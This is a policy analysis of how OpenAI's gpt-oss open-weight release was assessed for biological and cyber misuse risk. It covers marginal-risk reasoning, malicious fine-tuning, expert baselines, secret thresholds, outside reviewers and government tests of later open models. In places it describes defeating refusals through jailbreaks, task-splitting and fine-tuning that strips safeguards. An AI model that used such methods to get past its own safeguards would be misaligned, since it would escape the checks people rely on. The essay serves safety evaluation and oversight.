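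The third premise failed for sexual images made from photographs of real people without their consent. People had made such images in Photoshop for years, but open image models made it much easier for non-experts, and anyone could fine-tune one to depict a particular person. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable. The fourth premise holds for some kinds of phishing, since email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. It may fail for AI-generated images of child abuse, which could overwhelm the police.

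Kapoor and colleagues turn this reasoning into six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily new defences could counter that risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but they assumed that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and this assumption needs to be rechecked with each generation of models.

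They also say that the framework isn't enough by itself to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits of openness or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

The analyst also has to choose what to compare the release with. Kapoor and colleagues suggest a more restricted release of the same model, for example through an API, as one option. This is probably the most useful comparison for a developer that could host the model instead. In its comparison with o3, OpenAI used a version without refusals, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from the hosted model through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful task into harmless questions. But using an upper estimate of existing help makes a new release appear to add less than it does. The o3 comparison is better evidence about absolute risk than about the risk the release adds, because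 OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High capability.

A model can also add risk by being easier to run. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single processor, so it could make misuse easier even if it only matched the score of a model that needed a rack of them.

### When small additions accumulate

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test of dangerous capability and the threshold is 54. Five developers then release models, each scoring 3 points higher than the previous best. The best score rises to 55, which is above the threshold, though each release added only 3 points.

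In general, after *n* releases the best available score is

$$C_n=C_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

where *C*₀ is the starting score and δ is what each release adds. A developer that looks only at marginal risk limits its own δ, but this puts no limit on the sum.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI write that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could otherwise bring open-weight models to High or Critical capability without any clear jump. In the example, a test of absolute risk would stop the fifth release.

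It gives a less satisfying answer to a sixth developer, whose model also scores 55. Withholding that model would prevent little harm, because attackers can already download an equivalent one. But if every later developer reasons this way, the first developer to cross the threshold has in effect decided for all of them. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold. A developer could also report its model's gain over the best open-weight model of some fixed date. In the example, the fifth developer would then report a gain of 15 points rather than 3.

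The gpt-oss release shows that a finding about marginal risk can depend heavily on other companies' models. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than the unmodified DeepSeek model. After adding Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 during testing, OpenAI concluded that these two models were capable enough that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art, though gpt-oss itself had not become any safer.

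### Which way an unequal comparison errs

In its own biology tests, OpenAI gave the rival open-weight models no browser or adversarial fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates the rivals' worst-case capabilities. It therefore overestimates how much gpt-oss adds, which is measured as gpt-oss's score minus the best rival's.

The size of the error matters. The table uses the scores reported earlier to show how many percentage points gpt-oss was ahead of the best of the three rivals on each test. A negative number means a rival was ahead.

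| Version of gpt-oss-120b | Long-form biorisk | Tacit knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals, no browser | −14.3 | −7.6 | −1.3 | +5.3 |
| No refusals, browser, biology data | −5.3 | +1.1 | +4.4 | +7.3 |

The first row is closer to a fair comparison, since no model in it has a browser or extra biology training. On tacit knowledge and ProtocolQA, gpt-oss leads only in the second row, so its advantage may come entirely from those additions. On TroubleshootingBench, which is based on unpublished laboratory protocols, it leads in both rows, and Wallace and colleagues report that even the original model's lead is statistically significant. This result is the best evidence that gpt-oss extended what open-weight models could do.

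OpenAI replies that it didn't have the capacity to fine-tune every rival. It expects most of the differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss, so it concludes that any rival that still scores higher is more capable. This reasoning is sound for the long-form test, where Qwen and DeepSeek scored higher despite the disadvantage. On the other tests, the unequal set-up makes OpenAI's case harder to prove, because it exaggerates gpt-oss's advantage over existing models, which OpenAI wants to show is small.

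But this holds only if OpenAI's fine-tuning came close to what an attacker could achieve. If attackers later find a method that improves gpt-oss more than its rivals, the original comparison will have underestimated what the release added. Underestimating the rivals also means that nobody knows how dangerous the open-weight models already in circulation are, which is the main thing needed to judge absolute risk across the field.

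Giving every model in a comparison the same tools and fine-tuning is expensive. Casper and colleagues note that the computing needed for fine-tuning makes it particularly hard to run tampering tests on large numbers of models. OpenAI and SecureBio made their comparison partly equal by giving DeepSeek R1-0528 a browser on SecureBio's four tests, where the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average. OpenAI says the browsing software it used with DeepSeek introduced some uncertainty. A developer with a limited budget could give every model the same tools and fine-tune only the strongest rival, since the measured gain over existing models depends only on that rival.

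### The choice of expert baseline

To assess absolute risk, OpenAI compared its biology scores with those of human experts, mostly scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience. It used several kinds of expert baseline. The table shows how many percentage points two models scored above or below each one, based on the scores reported earlier.

| Test and baseline | Baseline score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | o3, no refusals, browser |
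|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk, approximate expert score | 20% | +51.5 | +52.0 |
| Tacit knowledge, 80th-percentile expert | 63% | +12.7 | +13.9 |
| Tacit knowledge, expert consensus | 80% | −4.3 | −3.1 |
| ProtocolQA, median expert | 42% | −13.8 | −2.8 |
| ProtocolQA, higher baseline | 54% | −25.8 | −14.8 |
| TroubleshootingBench, 80th-percentile expert | 36.4% | −10.7 | −4.2 |

On tacit knowledge, whether the models outperform experts depends on the baseline. Every model OpenAI tested beat the 80th-percentile expert, but none beat the consensus, which is the experts' most common answer. The consensus is usually better than an individual's answer because people's mistakes partly cancel out. For example, if five experts each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 68% of the time.

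OpenAI defines High capability in biology in terms of help for novices, so the 80th-percentile expert seems the more relevant standard. A novice who could consult one very good scientist at any hour would have substantial help, even if a panel of scientists would do better. But neither baseline measures how much a novice improves, which would require an uplift study. Wallace and colleagues give only the consensus figure in their description of the test, so someone who read only the research paper would learn that the models fell short of the expert consensus but not that they beat most individual experts.

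OpenAI's two documents also describe the 54% baseline for ProtocolQA differently. The model card calls it the consensus of the experts and gives their median as 42%. Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th-percentile score. The second description may be more likely, because the test requires written answers and it isn't obvious how to identify the most common answer as a consensus. gpt-oss scored well below even the median, so the verdict on it is the same either way. The choice of baseline could have mattered for o3, which scored only 2.8 points below the median.

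Some baselines also depend on few people. Twelve experts took TroubleshootingBench, so the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score. On that test, o3's shortfall of 4.2 points is about two of the 52 questions.

OpenAI had no human baseline for cybersecurity, but Wallace and colleagues expected a professional to solve all the cyber ranges and most of the capture-the-flag challenges. They treated a poor score as strong evidence that a model lacks key skills, but did not treat a good score as proof of High capability.

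### ProtocolQA and the unpublished thresholds

o3, which was close to OpenAI's High threshold, had already beaten the expert baselines on three of the four biology tests in use at the time. METR paid particular attention to the fourth, ProtocolQA, because a model's classification seemed as though it might depend on that test. METR's count of three seems to rely on the lower baseline for tacit knowledge, because o3 did not beat the consensus baseline.

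METR reports that an earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated models' performance. This was a serious problem because the judgement depended on that test alone. OpenAI fixed the test, retested every model and added TroubleshootingBench as a further test.

OpenAI was also advised to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. It declined, saying that the test gave a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. There is a case for keeping the test, but without it o3 would have exceeded the expert baseline on every remaining test in the original set, so ProtocolQA was also the main evidence that OpenAI's models had not reached High capability.

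How much this mattered depends on how OpenAI combines its test results, which it hasn't published. The model card lists five biology tests, including a virology test on which every model beat the average human score. The fine-tuned gpt-oss would have reached High capability if beating the experts on any one test were enough, but not if it had to beat them on all five. If it had to beat them on most, the result would depend on the tacit knowledge baseline, because gpt-oss passes three tests with the 63% baseline and two with the 80% baseline. OpenAI may use a different rule, but outsiders can't check its conclusion without knowing the rule.

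METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria and the reasons behind them. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". After OpenAI published the research paper, METR raised the matter again, and OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, why it chose them or how it registered them.

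The two answers are compatible. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, test results are indications, and the final decision is a judgement based on all the evidence. That is sensible up to a point, because no test score translates directly into a novice's chance of making a weapon, and a company that followed a fixed score mechanically could make a bad decision if the test was flawed. But registering a threshold in advance is meant to stop a company from moving it after seeing the results, and outsiders can't tell whether a secret threshold has moved. The "available safeguards" also matter little for a model whose weights anyone can change.

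METR proposes a compromise for cases where a developer keeps adding new tests. The developer would update its concrete thresholds regularly and share them with the public or with outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them. OpenAI could still depart from a threshold but would have to explain why.

The baselines in this dispute are already out of date for the strongest models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by December 2025 models outperformed PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, writing protocols and laboratory troubleshooting. AISI used its own tests, so the result doesn't show that a model has passed ProtocolQA, but it suggests that the leading models will soon match experts at protocol debugging, if they don't already.

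### Whether open weights need a lower threshold

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. A host's monitoring and bans reduce the risk, and publishing the weights removes those safeguards. Suppose a host stops nine out of ten attempts to misuse its model. If the weights were public and attackers made the same attempts, ten times as many would get through.

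This is a strong argument against judging an open-weight model by its capability as released. It is a weaker argument for a lower threshold when the developer has already fine-tuned the model as an attacker would, because that test accounts for the loss of safeguards. A hosted model that reaches OpenAI's High threshold can still be released with strong safeguards, as ChatGPT agent was, but the developer of an open-weight model has no comparable safeguards to add.

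The better reasons for a lower threshold are that the tests may underestimate what the model can do, that attackers' methods will improve, and that the developer can't correct a mistake. These reasons support a safety margin that depends on how uncertain the evaluation is. A developer that tried many strong attacks could justify a smaller margin than one that tried only a few.

Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the threshold should be. They recommend a holistic judgement that also considers society's ability to withstand misuse, which open models may improve by giving defenders better tools. A developer that followed this advice without publishing its reasoning would be open to the same complaint METR made about OpenAI.

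They do tie the release decision to the judgement. If the risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions, the developer can publish the weights. If the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, they recommend staged release or access restricted to approved users. If the model crosses one of their red lines, the developer should suspend the release. The middle option lets a developer act on an uncertain result without having to choose between releasing the model fully and not releasing it at all.

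### Testing in proportion to risk

Few developers can afford to repeat OpenAI's experiment for every model, and for many small models it would be a waste of money. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) addresses how much testing is reasonable. According to *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a summary of that work by the AI security company Irregular, a proportional evaluation must be suitable, meaning that it gives meaningful information about the risk; necessary, meaning that no less burdensome test would work equally well; and balanced, meaning that the information is worth the cost.

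A refusal test on the released weights takes few resources, but it is unsuitable for judging what an attacker could do with them. Large-scale reinforcement learning is suitable, but it may be unnecessary for a small model. The developer could first remove the model's refusals, give it standard tools and compare its score with the risk threshold. If the model scored far below the threshold, further training might not be worthwhile. If it came close, the developer would need to test it with large-scale reinforcement learning.

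In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) apply proportionality to open-weight models. They reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one satisfied the four approaches they label PE1 to PE4, and most satisfied none of their recommendations. Proportionality may therefore excuse some developers from the most demanding tests, but it is more common for developers to do too little evaluation.

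Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that equals them would get standardised tests, and one well below them would get only simplified evaluation. This is easy to apply, but like the marginal-risk argument, it relies on a baseline that rises as closed models improve. A model could be well behind them and still be above a fixed risk threshold, so distance from the threshold would be a safer guide.

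### How far open models trail closed ones

In 2025, OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was below the High capability threshold because it was less capable than o3, which was also below High. A developer can't make the same argument today by comparing its model with a leading closed model, because the closed model may itself be above the threshold. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology in July 2025 and, as a precaution, treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity in February 2026.

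In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and on longer cyber ranges. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the main range, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.

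On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models including GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had released with its precautions for High capability. An attacker can therefore download a model that performs about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on those tasks. This doesn't show that GLM-5.2 has High capability, because OpenAI's classification was precautionary, AISI did not test against OpenAI's threshold, and GLM-5.2 did less well on the ranges, which are closer to a real attack. But the accumulation problem is no longer only hypothetical, because the developer of the next model of similar strength could truthfully report that it adds little to what is already available.

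AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. It regards the ranges as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, and they lack the active defenders that a real network might have. It also notes that a model that stalls on a range may lack hacking skill or may be poor at long tasks. The results cover only cybersecurity, and AISI cautions against using them to estimate how far open models trail in biology.

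The past lag also doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large advances that AISI saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would match them between August and November 2026. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Moonshot's new model performed significantly below the most recent frontier models. This was only three months after the April advances, so the result is consistent with the earlier lag. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, and TechInformed reported that Moonshot has since published the model's weights.

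AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download models of similar ability. A developer can give defenders more time by delaying the release of its weights, which may be worthwhile even if the delay only postpones the risk.

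## What outside reviewers see, test and may say

Most of the evidence about gpt-oss comes from OpenAI, which designed the attack, ran most of the tests and wrote up the results while it was preparing to release the model. Readers can't easily check whether OpenAI did this carefully. Outside reviewers can check some of it for them, but how much depends on what the developer shows them, how long they have and what they may publish afterwards.

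OpenAI's worst-case argument depends on two premises, that its attack was strong enough and that the fine-tuned model stayed below High capability. Reviewers can test either premise thoroughly without learning anything about the other.

### Kinds of outside review

In a methodology review, outside reviewers examine how a developer designed and ran its tests, without running any themselves. METR notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses this term for assessments like METR's review of gpt-oss. A good reviewer can spot missing training data, a faulty test or a simulated attacker who is too weak. If the review comes early enough, the developer can fix the problem before the final experiment. The reviewer still has to trust the developer's account of the results.

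In an independent evaluation, outsiders run their own tests on the model. They may find mistakes in the developer's scores, and the developer can't choose only the tests on which its model looks safe. But if they test a version that the developer fine-tuned, and that fine-tuning was weak, their results may understate what an attacker could do. To find out whether a stronger attack was possible, they would have to fine-tune the model themselves.

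A developer that runs a test written by outsiders is still evaluating its own model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives the Beam model's score on a biology test that SecureBio wrote and Beam's developer ran. The developer could not choose the questions, but it controlled the set-up and decided what to report.

Invited red-teamers try whatever they think might reveal dangerous behaviour. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio employees with expertise in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics questioned one of OpenAI's hosted models. They judged that the model gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, though it still needed human input. Getting a model to do something dangerous proves that it can, but failing to do so shows only that these people didn't manage it in the time they had. Red-teamers testing an open-weight model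 also need a version without refusals, or they will spend their time getting past safeguards that an attacker would remove.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss also went through peer review, in which other researchers read a paper, question its authors and advise a conference or journal on whether to accept it. Wallace and colleagues published the study at ICLR 2026. Peer reviewers can make authors narrow a claim or explain a method, but these reviewers could not test the fine-tuned models because OpenAI never released their weights. ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each, and that the conference accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions. It aimed to notify authors before 26 January 2026, more than five months after OpenAI had published the gpt-oss weights. Acceptance is a judgement about a paper's value as research and doesn't mean that the reviewers endorsed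 the release.

Anyone can test an open-weight model after release without asking the developer. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes one such study by researchers from Scale, Princeton, the University of Maryland, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. They examined models that learn from DNA and protein sequences, such as the open-weight Evo 2. Developers of these models try to prevent misuse by removing data on dangerous pathogens before training. The researchers found that harmful knowledge may persist in a model anyway, and that common techniques, including fine-tuning, can recover it. A single result like this can refute a developer's claim about the worst case, but by then the developer can no longer withhold the weights.

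### What the gpt-oss reviewers saw

OpenAI engaged METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist whose research includes testing whether AI agents can exploit software flaws. According to METR, the reviewers received an early draft of the research paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of a fine-tuned model taking the tests. OpenAI adds that it shared details of the software that let the model use tools, and held a one-hour session where reviewers could question the paper's authors.

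The preliminary results and transcripts came from o4-mini, which OpenAI had already put through malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI ran its experiments on gpt-oss after receiving the reviewers' recommendations, so the reviewers could still influence the method. If they had first seen finished results for gpt-oss, OpenAI would have had less time and less reason to change anything.

Transcripts from o4-mini can't show how gpt-oss fails. The two models score similarly on general tests, but they may still go wrong in different ways. A reviewer who had seen gpt-oss mishandle its tools in the hacking tests might have suggested software to correct this.

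OpenAI also limited the recommendations it would consider to those that improved elicitation or added an evaluation, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines also included mitigations (ways of reducing the risk).

Fourteen business days is enough time to add training data or repeat a test, but probably not enough to recruit novices for an uplift study or to train gpt-oss on a large collection of the documents that OpenAI's filter had removed. Either experiment would have addressed a major gap in the evidence. A company can therefore follow every recommendation that meets its own criteria and still leave the largest uncertainties unresolved.

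METR advised OpenAI on its method and later compared that advice with the published paper. OpenAI writes in the model card that it engaged the reviewers to "independently review and validate" its methodology, but "validate" suggests more than METR describes. METR did not confirm that gpt-oss had stayed below High capability, and would have struggled to do so without knowing where OpenAI had set its thresholds. It also did not generally assess gpt-oss's capabilities or consider whether OpenAI should release the weights.

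### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio reviewed the method and also evaluated gpt-oss. According to OpenAI, SecureBio's work included fixed sets of questions, long biological design problems, tasks for agents and manual red-teaming.

Four of the tests were automated. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers essential knowledge, selected by experts, for working with pathogens. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions on basic laboratory methods. The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting experiments, and many of its questions include images. gpt-oss can't read images, so OpenAI gave every model only the 101 questions that don't need them. World-Class Biology has 70 questions on subjects that few experts know, and the written answers are marked against a rubric.

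In all of these except World-Class Biology, a question can have several correct answers. Each MBCT question lists four to ten statements, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, and a model scores only if it picks exactly the right combination. Guessing at each statement would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten, so the human experts' score of 33% is well above chance.

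The fine-tuned gpt-oss averaged 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser, which is a small lead for tests of this size. With 101 questions, the choice of questions alone can move a score near 40% by nearly 10 points. Averaging four tests of similar size would cut that to about 5 points. The models answered the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable, but part of the lead could still be due to chance.

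The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), about a coding model from Meta, has since given gpt-oss-120b a score of 47.4% (±6.2 points) on one of these tests, MBCT. The model tested appears to be the released version, without adversarial fine-tuning, and it still beat the human experts by about 14 points. Beam scored 48.5%. OpenAI stressed the protocol tests on which gpt-oss fell short of experts, but the MBCT result shows that the choice of test affects how dangerous a model appears.

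OpenAI's two accounts of SecureBio's work leave different impressions. Wallace and colleagues say that the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed similarly to o3, but OpenAI says in the model card that it remained below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". Both could be true, because the paper summarises only the automated tests, while the model card also covers the agent tasks and red-teaming. The model card gives no scores for these, so readers can't tell how far behind gpt-oss was. Wallace and colleagues also say that OpenAI and SecureBio ran the automated tests together, so the results are less independent than if SecureBio had run them alone.

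SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes all the automated tests except the virology one as non-public. Keeping the questions private makes the answers less likely to be in a model's training data, but other researchers then need SecureBio's help to repeat the work. The tests also change over time. Beam's developer used a February 2026 edition of World-Class Biology with 96 questions, so Beam's score isn't directly comparable with gpt-oss's.

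SecureBio finished its analysis before Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, so OpenAI relied on its own follow-up tests to conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do. The outside evidence alone had suggested that gpt-oss would add at least some capability.

OpenAI may well have been right, since Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference between the fine-tuned gpt-oss and either new model on the long-form biology test. But they did not run either new model on SecureBio's tests. A second round would have taken little work, because the questions and scoring methods already existed, and it would have given outside support to a claim OpenAI relied on.

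### What METR could publish

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval. METR says this did not change its conclusions but that it made one material edit. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High capability, and its description of the response originally mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because OpenAI considers the content of drafts confidential.

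The edit affected the high-urgency request that METR considered least fully met. Between the drafts, OpenAI may have clarified its criteria, weakened them or removed an explanation, or the changes may have been trivial. Readers can't tell which, but they know something is missing because METR disclosed the edit in a footnote.

METR published its account on 23 October 2025, 79 days after OpenAI released the weights. Until then, the public had only OpenAI's own description of the review, which appeared in the model card on the day of release. Approval may not explain the whole delay, since METR also needed to read the published paper. METR's criticism of the unpublished thresholds came too late to affect the release.

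There are good reasons for keeping parts of a review confidential. Reviewers may see material that would help an attacker, and Wallace and colleagues say they shared only high-level details of their procedure. Test questions lose their value if they leak into training data. A company is also more willing to show reviewers an unfinished draft if they can't quote from it, and reviewers can do more to improve a draft than a finished paper.

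A narrow scope has advantages too. METR is well qualified to judge an elicitation method, but not necessarily to judge whether the benefits of publishing a model outweigh the risks. A company is also more likely to act on recommendations before release if they are limited to what it can do in a few weeks.

None of this justifies letting the developer veto a reviewer's conclusions. The two sides could agree beforehand that the developer may remove hazardous details and specific trade secrets within a fixed number of days, and that the reviewer decides everything else. Reviewers who depend on companies for access may also worry about not being invited back. METR was willing to criticise OpenAI in public, but a less established reviewer might be more cautious.

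### Government tests after release

A government institute can test an open-weight model as soon as the weights are public, whether or not the developer cooperates. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment 22 days later. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. CAISI described the model's performance on safeguards and security as mixed.

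CAISI's hacking result agrees with the four-month lag that AISI measured on its short tasks, since Opus 4.6 was about four months old when GLM-5.2 came out. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, AISI measured a five-month lag on its short hacking tasks, while Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a lag of about eight months. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because CAISI's covers overall capability, including fields such as mathematics and natural science.

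CAISI also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which sets milestones for turning a software flaw into a usable attack. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, higher than GLM-5.2. Milestones make a test more informative when models rarely finish the whole task. On OpenAI's cyber ranges, for example, where every model scored zero without hints, a model that failed at the last step would have scored the same as one that failed at the first.

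The results of these assessments are best read as a minimum for what an attacker could get from the weights, not as the kind of worst-case estimate that OpenAI attempted. AISI made no special effort to bring out the models' best performance. CAISI compared GLM-5.2's capabilities with those of closed models and gave no separate capability figure for a version retrained for harm.

Refusals can lower the scores further. SecureBio reports that two hosted models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in its pathogen and molecular biology tests. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a test correctly but refuses half the questions at random. An evaluator who counts refusals as wrong answers would give it 30%. Scoring only the questions it answers would correct the error in this example, but would not if the refused questions were harder or easier than the rest. With an open-weight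 model, the evaluator can avoid the problem by first modifying the model so that it no longer refuses.

Government institutes may have interests of their own. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the open-weight models in these assessments all come from Chinese developers, whose progress CAISI measures against American models. AISI's separate tests are more valuable for this reason, though CAISI's scores aren't necessarily wrong.

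Government testing can also begin before the weights are public if the developer hosts the model first. The two institutes published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, before the end-of-month date Moonshot had announced for releasing the weights. AISI planned to test the model in the same way as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public. A few weeks of hosted access lets outsiders test a model while the developer can still hold back the weights, although an ordinary API doesn't let them fine-tune it as an attacker would.

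### What a useful review needs

Reviewers need access to the model the developer intends to publish, a version without refusals, and the developer's fine-tuned versions, with transcripts of the tests on them. At least one outside team should also do its own fine-tuning, since otherwise nobody outside the company has tested whether the developer's attack was strong enough.

Developers often restrict access to weights because someone might steal them. This reason is weaker when the developer plans to release the same weights publicly a few weeks later. Theft could still matter, because the review might persuade the developer not to publish, and a version already fine-tuned for harm is more dangerous than the original. But reviewers could work on the developer's own computers, or use a service that lets them train a model without downloading it.

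Developers can grant some of this access, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Before release, SecureBio tested several versions of the model, including one without safeguards. That version set a new high score on one biological design task, while the version OpenAI planned to launch refused the task. The case for testing without safeguards is stronger for a model that anyone will be able to modify than for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI was going to host that model and could keep its safeguards in place.

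Judging by CAISI's 22 days, an institute with its tests ready could probably assess a new model in about a month. Fine-tuning the model for harm would probably take longer. Developers can save time by starting with an earlier model, as OpenAI did, provided reviewers later see the results for the model being released. Developers should also leave time to repeat the main comparisons if a strong rival model appears.

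Together, the reviewers need to understand model training and each dangerous field. OpenAI's choice of METR, SecureBio and Kang was sensible in this respect because it combined experience in capability testing, biology and hacking. Reviewers' accounts should appear no later than the model card, so that readers don't have to rely on the developer's summary.

The review also has to finish while the developer can still change its tests, delay the release or cancel it. OpenAI gave its reviewers a chance to improve the method but did not ask METR about the release. A developer that doesn't want outsiders to decide on the release could still ask them whether the evidence shows that the model stays below the threshold. An evaluator is well placed to answer this if the developer discloses the threshold.

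## Publishing which recommendations were adopted

OpenAI released gpt-oss with a list of its outside reviewers' recommendations and how it had responded. METR, one of the reviewers, published its own account eleven weeks later. Readers can use the two documents to check whether the advice changed the experiment and where METR disagrees with OpenAI. They couldn't check either if OpenAI had said only that experts had reviewed its methods.

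Publication also let METR press OpenAI for more information. OpenAI did not disclose that it had internal thresholds for High capability until METR had read the finished paper and asked again.

### Reconciling the counts

OpenAI reports that its reviewers submitted 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as high urgency. It explains why it turned down the other three high-urgency items. OpenAI must have acted on two of the ten lower-urgency recommendations, but it doesn't list the eight it didn't adopt.

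Its list of implemented recommendations has ten entries rather than eleven. Some entries combine several actions. One covers checking that the model never refused ProtocolQA questions, adding training data and building a new test. METR's six high-urgency requests match six entries fairly closely, so the other four presumably cover five recommendations, though readers can't tell which entry covers two.

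METR made 17 of the recommendations and judged the outcome of each. The table rearranges its figures.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented | Partly addressed | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

METR also writes that OpenAI said in the model card that it had incorporated nine of the 17 recommendations. The August 2025 model card has no figures for individual reviewers, so METR may have got the number from OpenAI's direct reply. The counts of eight and nine differ because METR considers its request for clear High criteria only partly addressed, while OpenAI lists it among the recommendations it implemented.

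The urgency labels are harder to reconcile. METR gave 11 of its recommendations a lower urgency, but OpenAI's totals imply at most ten lower-urgency recommendations from all the reviewers combined. METR also counts three of its lower-urgency recommendations as implemented, while OpenAI's totals imply at most two.

A single change would remove both discrepancies. Suppose that OpenAI treated as high urgency one implemented recommendation that METR had rated lower. Every published total then fits:

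| Outcome, by OpenAI's count | METR | Other reviewers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| High urgency, acted on | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| High urgency, not adopted | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Lower urgency, acted on | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lower urgency, not adopted | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 17 | 5 | 22 |

This is only one possible reconstruction. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations from different reviewers, in which case the reviewers other than METR made more than five. But if the table is right, the three refusals that OpenAI explained all concerned advice from SecureBio or Daniel Kang, and the eight recommendations it left out were all METR's. According to METR's figures, four of those eight would then be requests for more evaluations, two would concern elicitation, one would be a mitigation and one a request for information.

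Neither organisation has published what those eight recommendations said. METR reports that OpenAI gave it reasons for the ones it did not adopt, so publishing most of those reasons would have taken little extra work.

### Four requests and what came of them

METR asked OpenAI to fine-tune gpt-oss on biology data that was more like ProtocolQA, and it considers the request met by a dataset of protocols in which o3 inserted errors. But Wallace and colleagues say their own early experiments led them to build that dataset. Both accounts may be true, since OpenAI says it added "more" protocol-debugging data after the review, which suggests it already had some. A published record can show that a change followed a request, but the developer might have made the same change anyway.

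In its entry for this item, OpenAI says it tested such data "to confirm no harmful uplift". That is a strange aim for an elicitation experiment, where researchers should be trying hard to raise the score. The wording is probably loose, since Wallace and colleagues say they built the data to improve the model's protocol debugging. The biology training as a whole raised the ProtocolQA score by 2.6 points, which could easily be chance.

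METR asked OpenAI to report refusal rates before and after adversarial fine-tuning, and to separate failures due to refusal from failures due to lack of ability. OpenAI says it did both. Wallace and colleagues describe how often the model refused before and after the anti-refusal training. They also give scores for a version trained only to stop refusing, which show how much of each improvement came from compliance. METR accepted this. The answer is reasonable, but readers have to gather the figures from several parts of the paper, and a single table of refusal rates for each test would have been more useful.

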